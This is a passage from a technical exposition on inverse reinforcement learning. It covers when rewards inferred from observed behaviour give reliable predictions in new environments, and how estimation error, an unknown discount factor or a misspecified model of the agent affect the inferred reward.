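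Applied economists often resolve the ambiguity by setting the payoffs of a reference action to zero. In the original two-state environment, with "stay" as the reference action, this gives a reward of 1 for switching in A and −2 for switching in B. This seemingly neutral choice fits the behaviour perfectly, but if the two actions swap effects in A, a planner that uses this reward and starts in A will stay there and earn none of the true reward.

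Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which predictions survive whatever the reference payoffs are. Write $r_a$ for the list of payoffs of action $a$ in every state, and $J$ for the reference action. Every fitting reward satisfies

$$r_a=A_a\,r_J+b_a,\qquad A_a=(I-\gamma T_a)(I-\gamma T_J)^{-1},$$

where the data determine $b_a$. A prediction is safe if the new choice probabilities don't depend on $r_J$. When a policy changes only the dynamics or the discount factor, this requires $A_a$ to be the same before and after for every action, which is another form of the rank test with one observed environment. Their framework also covers policies that change the payoffs or the available actions.

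| Policy change | Do all fitting rewards predict the same choices? |
|---|---|
| Add amounts fixed in advance to any payoffs | Yes |
| Multiply every payoff by the same positive number | Yes |
| Remove an action and leave the states and dynamics alone | Yes |
| Multiply payoffs by percentages that differ between actions | No |
| Give one group another group's payoffs for one action only | No |
| Give one group another group's payoffs for all actions | Yes if both face the same dynamics, otherwise rarely |
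| Add an action with a payoff fixed in advance | No |
| Change the dynamics or the discount factor | Only if every $A_a$ stays the same |

Potential shaping explains the pattern. Two rewards that fit the observed behavior differ by shaping, and adding the same amounts to both doesn't change that difference. Removing an action is also harmless, because shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, including those that never use the action. Changing some payoffs by a percentage scales only part of the difference, so it is no longer shaping. Prediction fails for a similar reason when an action with a known payoff is added, because the observer doesn't know the level of the existing payoffs. The prediction is safe if the new action copies an existing one with a known reduction in payoff.

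Suppose a government wants the two-state agent to leave A more often, and pays it 1 for each switch out of A. Under the true reward, the soft-optimal agent at temperature 1 would then switch in A 73 per cent of the time, up from 59 per cent. The look-alike reward gives the same forecast. Now suppose the government instead multiplies the agent's own payoff from switching in A by 1.1. The true payoff is 0, so the agent still switches 59 per cent of the time. The look-alike's payoff rises from 6 to 6.6, and its forecast is 68 per cent. Another reward that fits the agent's past choices gives −6 for switching in A. The policy lowers this to −6.6, and the forecast falls to 48 per cent. Even unlimited data on the agent's past choices therefore can't determine whether this policy would encourage or discourage switching.

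Real policies often change costs by a percentage. Kalouptsidi and colleagues discuss Rust's well-known 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine. The remaining ambiguity would be harmless if the price of an engine rose by a fixed sum, but not if higher wages raised the whole cost of replacement by some percentage, because the data don't reveal the size of that cost.

Their simulation of firms entering and leaving a market shows how a convenient assumption leads to a bad forecast. An economist who sets a firm's fixed costs to zero will overestimate its profits. The estimated entry costs must then be high to explain why firms don't all enter, and the estimated scrap values must be high to explain why some leave. As a result, the model greatly overstates the value of a subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost, and predicts that firms will enter and exit repeatedly to collect it. Setting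 scrap values to zero instead makes the estimated entry costs too low or even negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested the theory on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model by Scott had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used land resale prices to measure the owners' value function, which choices alone do not reveal, and statistically rejected Scott's assumption. The versions of the model with and without this assumption nevertheless gave the same estimate of how much land use responds in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. But their predictions for a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax, differed even in direction. This test is stronger evidence than a simulation, although it depends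 on land prices being a good measure of what land is worth to its owners.

Predicting how much a policy would benefit the agent is harder than predicting the agent's choices, but with fixed payments the remaining ambiguity is harmless for both. In the example, the payment of 1 for leaving A raises the soft value of A by 0.86 and that of B by 0.16 under every fitting reward. If all payoffs are doubled instead, all fitting rewards still predict the same choices, but they disagree about the benefit. The soft value of A rises by 6 more under the look-alike than under the true reward.

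Many applied studies forecast behavior under changed dynamics, such as more volatile demand, which is not safe in general. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that most of these forecasts are still valid if the assumed form of the payoff is correct. In their model, the payoff is the sum of a part that depends on a known measure of market conditions, such as variable profit, and a part that doesn't, such as an entry cost. If market conditions vary enough, the payoff's response to them can be inferred from choices. A forecast for more volatile conditions is then safe, even though the entry cost remains unknown. As in Windy Gridworld, the target environment differs only in a variable the agent can't influence, but here an assumption about the payoff replaces the additional environments.

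### What to do when the test fails

Consider again an observer who has seen one soft-optimal agent in the original two-state environment, at a discount factor of 0.5. The target is the environment where the actions in A swap effects, and the planner starts in A. The test fails, so the rewards that fit the agent's behavior do not all lead to the same choice in the target. Suppose the observer knows nothing else about the rewards except that they all lie between −1 and 1. Without some bound like this, the possible loss from a wrong choice is unlimited.

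Within these bounds, staying in B is optimal under every reward that fits. The rewards differ only on whether leaving A is optimal. With $p$ and $q$ the amounts added to the values of A and B, as before, going to B is better than looping in A by $1-1.5(p-q)$. Since the bounds allow $p-q$ to range from −1 to 4/3, this advantage lies between −1 and 2.5. The range includes zero, so it doesn't settle whether to leave A. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop general methods for computing such ranges and allowing for sampling error in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*. If nobody has to act yet, reporting the range is the most honest answer.

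The table compares four ways to proceed. The best plan earns a true total of 1.

| Choice | Plan in A | True total | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an arbitrary fitting reward, here $p=1$ and $q=0$ | Loop in A | 0 | 2.5 |
| Use the average of the fitting rewards | Go to B | 1 | 1 |
| Minimise the largest possible shortfall | Go to B with probability 5/9 at each step | 0.71 | 0.71 |
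| Observe the agent at a discount factor of 0.9 first | Go to B | 1 | 0 |

Making another observation is the only choice that removes the disagreement, so it should come first whenever it is possible and the stakes justify it. The observer can watch an agent in any available environment that reveals the numbers the target depends on, even if it isn't the target itself, and can use the rank test to check each candidate in advance. In the example, a discount factor of 0.9 would be enough. If the observer can list a few reward functions that fit the existing observations but lead to different plans in the target, a good candidate is an environment where they also lead to clearly different behaviour.

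Larian and colleagues automate a similar choice for a teacher who already knows the reward and wants a learner to infer it. Their algorithm picks environments that each rule out different rewards, then chooses feedback within them that takes little effort to give. They report much lower losses in environments the learner had not seen than with feedback spread evenly on the same budget. An observer who doesn't know the reward can't copy the method exactly, because the teacher uses the reward to work out what each piece of feedback would rule out. Such an observer can more easily use their results on types of feedback. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than comparisons, corrections or emergency stops when only five queries were allowed, but comparisons narrowed it down most when queries were unlimited.

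If no informative environment is available, the planner has to choose among the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, argue that picking an arbitrary one, as many methods do, is too optimistic. They favour the policy with the smallest average shortfall over the fitting rewards. Computing it is simpler than it sounds. If $w(r)$ is the weight on each reward, with the weights adding up to 1, the average shortfall of a policy $\pi$ is

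$$\int w(r)\Big[\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}(r)-V^{\pi}(r)\Big]dr=\text{constant}-V^{\pi}(\bar r),\qquad \bar r=\int w(r)\,r\,dr,$$

because the best attainable value doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. It is therefore enough to plan with the average reward $\bar r$, called the centroid when all the weights are equal. In the example, the centroid gives −0.26 for staying in A, −0.17 for switching in A, 0.64 for staying in B and −0.46 for switching in B, and a planner that uses it goes to B.

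The average depends on which rewards it includes and how it weights them. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others before any data arrive. In the two-state environment, a reward drawn at random in this way makes "stay in both states" optimal 14 per cent of the time, and each of the other three deterministic policies 29 per cent. Lazzati and Metelli propose weights that remove this bias for optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents. They also derive a formula for the centroid in these cases and an algorithm that provably estimates it efficiently from recorded demonstrations. The average can still lead to the wrong plan, because an agent whose real reward had $p-q=1$ would have produced the same data and the same average, and for that agent looping in A is the better plan.

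Minimising the largest possible shortfall requires no weights and gives a guarantee for every reward within the bounds. In the example, it cuts the largest possible shortfall from 1 to 0.71. The resulting plan hedges by sometimes remaining in A, so it earns 0.71 instead of 1 under the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli object that this approach can be too conservative, that the bounds introduce a bias of their own, and that the computation is hard in general. These are good reasons to prefer the average for recurring decisions with modest stakes. The case for the guarantee is stronger when there is a single decision and one large loss would be unacceptable.

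## Allowing for estimation error and a wrong model of the agent

The rank tests assume that the observer knows exactly the dynamics, the policies and how the agent turns rewards into choices. In practice, the observer has to estimate the dynamics and policies from finite data and assume a model of the agent. Even when two environments identify the reward in theory, the observer can therefore have too little data to estimate it accurately, and a small error in the model of the agent can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

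### Rank on estimated dynamics

The rank of a matrix is a whole number, so it can jump when one entry changes slightly. Suppose switching out of A succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and an observer watches two agents in this environment, both with a discount factor of 0.5. The second agent adds no information, and the matrix $M$ of the exact rank test has rank 2. But estimates of the success rate from finite records might be 80 per cent for one agent and 81 per cent for the other. The estimated matrix then has rank 3, so the exact test wrongly implies that the reward is identified up to a constant.

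Rolland and colleagues therefore use singular values, which change gradually. These are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number that are above zero. The smallest singular value of $M$ is always zero, because a constant added to the reward can't be inferred from behaviour. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the second-smallest singular value is positive.

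Let $\sigma$ be the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix. Suppose that each action's estimated transition matrix differs from the true one by at most $\epsilon$, measured by how far the difference can stretch a vector of length 1. The true environments then pass the exact test if

$$\sigma>\epsilon\,\sqrt{2|A|}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The proof uses Weyl's inequality, by which an error in a matrix moves each singular value by no more than the error's own largest stretch. $M$ consists of $2|A|$ blocks, each wrong by at most $\epsilon$ times a discount factor, so its total error is at most the right-hand side. (The published theorem refers to an eigenvalue, but $M$ is square only when there are two actions, and the proof uses singular values.)

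In the example with success rates of 80 and 81 per cent, $\sigma$ is about 0.003. An error of one percentage point in a single success rate gives $\epsilon\approx0.014$, so the condition fails, as it should. This doesn't prove that the reward is unidentified, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The table applies the condition to the original two-state environment for two pairs of discount factors. Both pairs pass the exact test.

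| | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-smallest singular value | 0.33 | 0.044 |
| Largest tolerated $\epsilon$ | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| The same, as an error in the success rate of "switch" in both states | 9 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Observed uses of each action that guarantee this accuracy with 95 per cent confidence | about 360 | about 5,900 |
| Error in the inferred reward for staying in B, if the observer overstates the second agent's switching rate in A by one percentage point | 0.04 | 0.33 |

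The sample sizes come from a bound that Rolland and colleagues prove, in which the error in the dynamics falls with the square root of the number of observations. The last row concerns an error in a policy, which their condition doesn't cover. I based that row on the hand calculation that recovered the true reward from two discount factors. The calculation divides by 0.8 for the first pair and by 0.1 for the second, so the same error is magnified eight times as much for the second pair, whose discount factors are nearly equal.

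### Rewards that nearly fit

With finite data, the observer can find only rewards that nearly fit, and some of them may be badly wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case where the exact opposite of the true reward nearly fits. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 earns 1 per step in a good state and nothing in a bad one. In one environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, so its choices reveal nothing about its reward. In the other, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it slightly, say to 0.26.

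This pair passes the exact rank test. But at temperature 1, the agent avoids the worse action in the bad state only 50.2 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for an agent with the opposite reward. Telling the two agents apart would take roughly 50,000 visits to that state. In a new environment where the bad state always leads to the good one and the agent can then stay there or leave, a strictly optimal planner with the opposite reward leaves every time. If it starts in each state half the time, its total true reward averages 5, compared with 9.5 for the best plan.

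Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles to measure how different two environments are. In each environment, the changes to the reward that behaviour can't reveal form a subspace with one dimension per state. The first principal angle is the angle between the two most nearly parallel directions, one from each subspace. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the change that adds the same constant to every reward. The second is positive exactly when the rank test passes.

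They define the angles for environments that share a discount factor, but the definition also works when the discount factors differ. For the two-state environment, the second angle is 37 degrees between the original dynamics and the version with the actions in A swapped. It is 15 degrees between discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and 2 degrees between 0.5 and 0.55.

Suppose that under the fitted reward, each observed agent's policy falls at most $\hat\varepsilon$ short of the best score, including the bonus for randomness. Let $\theta$ be the second principal angle. Then, under any dynamics at all, the policy computed from the fitted reward falls short under the true reward by at most

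$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C\sin^2(\theta/2)}.$$

The number $C$ depends on the size of the problem, the discount factor, the range of possible rewards and how much the agent randomises. The theorem also requires every policy to visit every state with some minimum frequency.

For small angles, halving the angle makes the bound about four times weaker. The constant is a bigger problem. The paper's explicit formula allows a loss of about nine million times $\hat\varepsilon$ for the original two-state environment and the version with swapped actions, when all rewards are between −1 and 1, the temperature is 1, and the agent is equally likely to start in each state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. In their gridworld simulations, with two agents facing winds from different directions, stronger wind widened the angle and improved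 both the recovered reward and its transfer. These results support using the angle to measure how informative a pair is, but they don't support the size of the bound.

They also prove that a reward fitted in one environment causes little loss in a new one if the possible rewards are bounded, the fit is close, and the largest principal angle between the two environments is small. Bounding the rewards excludes the earlier examples in which a tiny change in dynamics ruined a plan, because those examples needed rewards of unlimited size.

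### How many demonstrations are enough

In the 2024 analysis, the number of demonstrations needed from each agent to reach a near-fit of $\hat\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\hat\varepsilon^2$. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improve this to roughly $1/\hat\varepsilon$ for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Ignoring constants, a near-fit of one ten-millionth would take about ten million demonstrations instead of a hundred trillion.

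The improved result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that behaviour identifies the weights. With $n$ trajectories, the squared error in the weights is proportional to $1/n$, so halving the error itself takes four times as many trajectories. When the dynamics are deterministic and some reward of this form explains the agent, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. If no reward of this form explains the agent, the guarantee still holds, but the error is measured from the best-fitting weights.

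This measure of error counts mistakes more heavily the more they affect behaviour. The estimate of a reward weight that hardly affects choices in the observed environment can therefore remain far off while the measured error is small, and that weight may be decisive in other environments. More trajectories from the same environment correct the estimate slowly, but a better-chosen environment can correct it faster.

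Villin, Freihaut and colleagues study how to choose such environments from a fixed list in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their learner first observes the agent under each available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the dynamics that should reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least well. After the first phase, the worst loss across the list falls in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the list can reveal, not on the length of the list.

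For dynamics outside the list, the bound has a second term that more data cannot reduce. It comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no environment on the list reveals. This term is zero when the exact target test passes.

They tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes that shared a reward. A version that skipped the first phase reached the same worst-case loss after 20 trajectories as cycling through the mazes did after 100. This version often chose mazes whose goals were all walled off. An agent in such a maze moves at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same. The agents were simulated and exactly soft-optimal, so these results don't show how well the method would work with people.

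### A slightly wrong discount factor

More data reduce sampling error but can't correct a wrong model of the agent. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model is wrong. They measure the error with a STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Their version standardises a reward by replacing it with the reward that has the smallest sum of squares among those that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution.

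A model of the agent is robust to a given mistake, within some tolerance, if every reward inferred under the mistake lies within that tolerance of the true reward. Models of soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents are not robust at any tolerance below 0.5 if the discount factor is even slightly wrong. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect the next state. The same holds for any mistake about the dynamics when rewards can depend on the next state.

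The two-state environment shows where the 0.5 comes from. Suppose two agents have a discount factor of 0.51. Their rewards come from applying potential shaping at 0.51 to the true reward of the running example, adding 600 to the value of A for one agent and subtracting 600 for the other. The two agents behave identically, so an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 must infer the same rewards for both.

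At a discount factor of 0.5, however, the shaping no longer cancels. For each arrival in A, the first agent's reward effectively adds a penalty of 6 to the original reward, and the second agent's adds a bonus of 6. The two rewards are 0.996 apart, so any reward the observer picks is at least 0.498 from one of them. Larger potentials bring the distance between the two arbitrarily close to 1.

With wrong dynamics, next-state redistribution has the same effect, just as it did when the dynamics changed.

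Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed policy. In any model where the policy varies continuously with the reward, two rewards almost the maximum distance apart can produce almost identical policies. If the true reward in the running example were a hundred times smaller, a soft-optimal agent at temperature 1 would choose with probabilities within about a third of a percentage point of even odds. The same is true of an agent with the negative of that reward, which is at distance 1 from it.

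### How much the worst case matters

An agent with such weak preferences has little to lose, so a mistake about its reward does little harm in absolute terms. The STARC distance ignores scale, so it counts this mistake as much as one about strong preferences. The discount-factor example has a similar weakness, since it needs rewards in the hundreds to hide a difference of 1. If the observer knew that no reward exceeded 10 in magnitude, mistaking a discount factor of 0.51 for 0.5 could distort the comparison between arriving in A and arriving in B by at most about 0.13 per step. Staying in B is worth 1, so the optimal plan would not change.

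Other results suggest that the damage is often limited. In the earlier two-agent example, an observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.8 when the true value was 0.9 still found the right plan. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to agents that don't fit the model exactly, for instance when the observer assumes the wrong temperature. The extra loss is proportional to how far the agent's policy falls short of the one the model predicts, so small deviations add little loss, but the guarantee requires bounded rewards and known features. Experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), cited by Skalse and Abate, found that wrong models of human choice can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves.

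Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with learning what people want, and for that purpose it matters which of two weakly held preferences a person has. Their definition of robustness allows the analyst to restrict the set of possible rewards, so a good restriction could restore a guarantee. The theorems rule out a guarantee based only on the model being nearly right. The analyst must also give a separate justification for excluding rewards that are dominated by huge potentials or are too weak to affect behaviour.

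### When the discount factor is unknown

An analyst who doesn't trust an assumed discount factor might try to estimate it. Choices in one environment are not enough, since Magnac and Thesmar's result implies that for every discount factor, some reward fits those choices. Economists therefore use an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some circumstance affects an agent's future prospects but not its immediate payoff. The agent's response to that circumstance then shows how much weight it gives to the future.

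Suppose the observer of the soft-optimal agent knows that every action except staying in B earns the same amount, but not how much more staying in B earns. Let $D$ be the soft value of B minus that of A. The two actions in A differ only in where they lead, so the log odds of switching there give

$$\gamma D=0.348.$$

The log odds of staying in B are 1.348. Subtracting the same 0.348 shows that staying there earns 1 more than any other action. The formula for fitting rewards, applied to the two staying actions, then gives

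$$1=0.652+(1-\gamma)D.$$

So $(1-\gamma)D$ is also 0.348, and the discount factor must be 0.5.

The estimate depends on the restriction being correct. If switching out of B actually reduced the agent's reward by 0.2, the same calculation would give a discount factor of 0.38, and we could not detect the error from the agent's behaviour.

A change in dynamics can also help identify an unknown discount factor that both observed agents share. If the look-alike were the true reward, the agents' behaviour in the original environment and in the version with swapped actions would determine the discount factor, because no reward would fit both policies at any other value. With the true reward, the same two environments give no information about the discount factor, because both actions in A earn zero and swapping their effects only swaps their names. Whether a second environment helps can therefore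 depend on the reward, which the observer doesn't know in advance.

### When the agent may be irrational

The observer may be wrong about more than the discount factor, and may not know at all how the agent turns its preferences into actions. Skalse and Abate summarise several impossibility results that Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove for inferring both the reward and the agent's biases from its behaviour. Even if a learning algorithm prefers the simplest combination of reward and decision rule, some degenerate combinations explain the behaviour just as well.

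One degenerate explanation reverses both the reward and the agent's aim. The agent in the two-state environment might soft-optimally maximize the total true reward, or it might soft-optimally minimize the total of that reward's negative. The two explanations predict the same action probabilities in every environment, so no number of environments can distinguish them, and the second is hardly more complicated than the first. A third explanation gives the agent no preferences and treats its action probabilities as a fixed habit. This fits the agent's behavior in the first environment perfectly, but a second environment with different dynamics can rule it out if the agent adapts.

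The observer therefore needs some information about the agent's reasoning that doesn't come from the behaviour being explained. For example, the observer could watch people pursue a known goal, learn what mistakes they typically make, and allow for those mistakes when inferring unknown goals. This assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the decision rule and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah's group ran into significant practical difficulties.

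### Warning signs

The clearest sign of a wrong assumption about the agents is that no single reward fits the behaviour in both environments. In the two-state environment at two discount factors, if both agents have the same reward and temperature, the log odds of switching in A plus the log odds of switching in B should be the same for both. With the true reward and temperature 1, the sum is −1. If the second agent's temperature were 2, its sum would be −0.5, and the analyst would know that the agents differed in temperature or reward, or that the model was wrong.

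Some mismatch is normal in finite data. If the analyst observes each agent visit each state 10,000 times, the difference between the two sums has a standard error of about 0.05. A difference of 0.03 is therefore within normal sampling error, but a difference of 0.3 is cause for concern.

Larger problems allow more checks of this kind. The number of independent checks is the number of rows in $M$ minus its rank. The two-state environment allows only one, but a pair of environments with ten states and four actions allows $40-19=21$ if it identifies the reward up to a constant.

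A wrong model of the agent can still fit the data perfectly. Suppose that both agents in the two-state environment are Boltzmann-rational, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, but the analyst assumes they are soft-optimal. Each agent's log odds also add up to −1, so a single reward fits both policies exactly. With the reward for staying in A set to 0, the inferred rewards are 0.08 for switching in A, 1.19 for staying in B and 0.11 for switching in B, instead of the true 0, 1 and 0. More data would make the analyst more confident in these values without correcting them.

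For this reason, the analyst should also repeat the inference under other plausible assumptions and compare the resulting plans for the target environment. Here the wrong model is harmless if the target is the environment where the actions in A swap effects, because the inferred and true rewards both lead to B. If plausible discount factors, temperatures or decision rules lead to different plans, the choice of plan depends on an assumption the analyst has not tested. If the fitted rewards change a lot when the estimated policies change by a percentage point, that is another bad sign, and usually means that the observed environments are too similar.
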